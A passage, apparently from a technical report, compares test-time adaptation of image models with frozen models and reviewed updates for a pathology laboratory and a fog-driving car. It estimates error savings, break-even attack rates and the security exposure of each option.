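Continual adaptation helps most during the wait for the reviewed update, when it would prevent about 425 errors compared with averaging over several views. After that, the reviewed update is slightly more accurate and can't drift, so the laboratory could adapt the model continually for six months and then switch to the update. This would give about 575 errors in the first year.

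If we also assume that an attack would raise the adapting model's error rate to 25%, the break-even share is (12 − 5.2) / (25 − 5.2), or 34%. The attack and the recovery from it would have to last about two of the six months to cancel the benefit. Outsiders can submit slides to this server only if the laboratory's archive is exposed, and an intruder with that access could alter slides directly. Adaptation therefore adds fairly little security risk.

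The choice of adaptation method is a bigger concern. Tent's average error rate in the same study was 12.1%, so it would prevent no more errors than several views, and at some hospitals it did no better than guessing. The laboratory should check whether its method works on its own slides before switching adaptation on. A pathologist could label 300 slides from the new scanner. The frozen model would be expected to make about 38 errors on them and ROID about 16, which is a large enough difference to detect, but one check can't show that the model will still be accurate four months later. If the laboratory can't spare the pathologist's time, several views followed by a reviewed update is the safer choice.

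The answer changes if the laboratory sends its slides to a pooled cloud service. Any other customer could then influence the laboratory's results, and the laboratory could not find out who those customers are. It should ask the provider whether customers share batches or weights. If they do, it should insist on a separate copy of the model or use one of the options that process each slide alone.

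### A car in fog

The best figures for a car come from Fang and colleagues' closed-loop tests of P²-TTA, which used image noise in place of fog. Cars with frozen planners collided on 66% of the noisy routes and cars with adapting planners on 56%, compared with 36% on clean images. These rates are far too high for a real road and come from a small sample, so only the pattern is useful.

Suppose the worst, that every attack on an adapting car ends in a collision while a frozen car is unaffected. Suppose also that attacks are equally likely in clear weather and in fog, and that adaptation changes nothing in clear weather. The break-even share then depends heavily on how often the car drives in fog:

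| Share of drives in fog | Break-even share of drives under attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 23% |

A car that rarely drives in fog gains little from adaptation but would be open to attack on every drive. It could avoid most of this exposure by adapting only when it detects fog. The break-even share would then be 23% of foggy drives, however rare fog is. An attacker who can blur the camera might still be able to trigger adaptation.

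The assumption that a frozen car is unaffected is too generous. Mirrors, false signs and sensor interference work on frozen models too, and the second break-even formula counts only the additional harm. Since a single car doesn't share its batches with strangers, that additional harm may be small. The options differ more in speed and in how long an attack could last:

| Option | Time per frame | Likely benefit in fog | How long a malicious input could affect the model |
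|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No extra | None | Not at all |
| Frozen model, several views | One prediction per view, so probably only two or three | Probably small | Not at all |
| Single-frame adaptation | Often too slow | Untested in a moving car | Until the reset after that frame |
| Continual adaptation, reset after each drive | About 20 milliseconds on average for P²-TTA, on a data-centre processor | Fewer simulated collisions | Until the end of the drive |
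| Reviewed update | No extra | Probably the largest, if developers have enough foggy data | Until the next version, but only if it passes the tests |

Unlike the laboratory, a car can also slow down, hand control to a human driver or stay parked until the fog clears. This makes a frozen model much less dangerous in fog than its error rate implies, so an operator should compare adaptation with a frozen model that takes these precautions. For a robotaxi company that can suspend its service for a few hours, the simulator evidence is too weak to justify live adaptation. The case for adaptation is stronger in a region where fog lasts for weeks, or for a vehicle that can't safely stop when conditions change mid-journey. Such a vehicle should still discard its adapted weights after the drive and not share them with the fleet, because sharing them would let one attacked car affect all the others.
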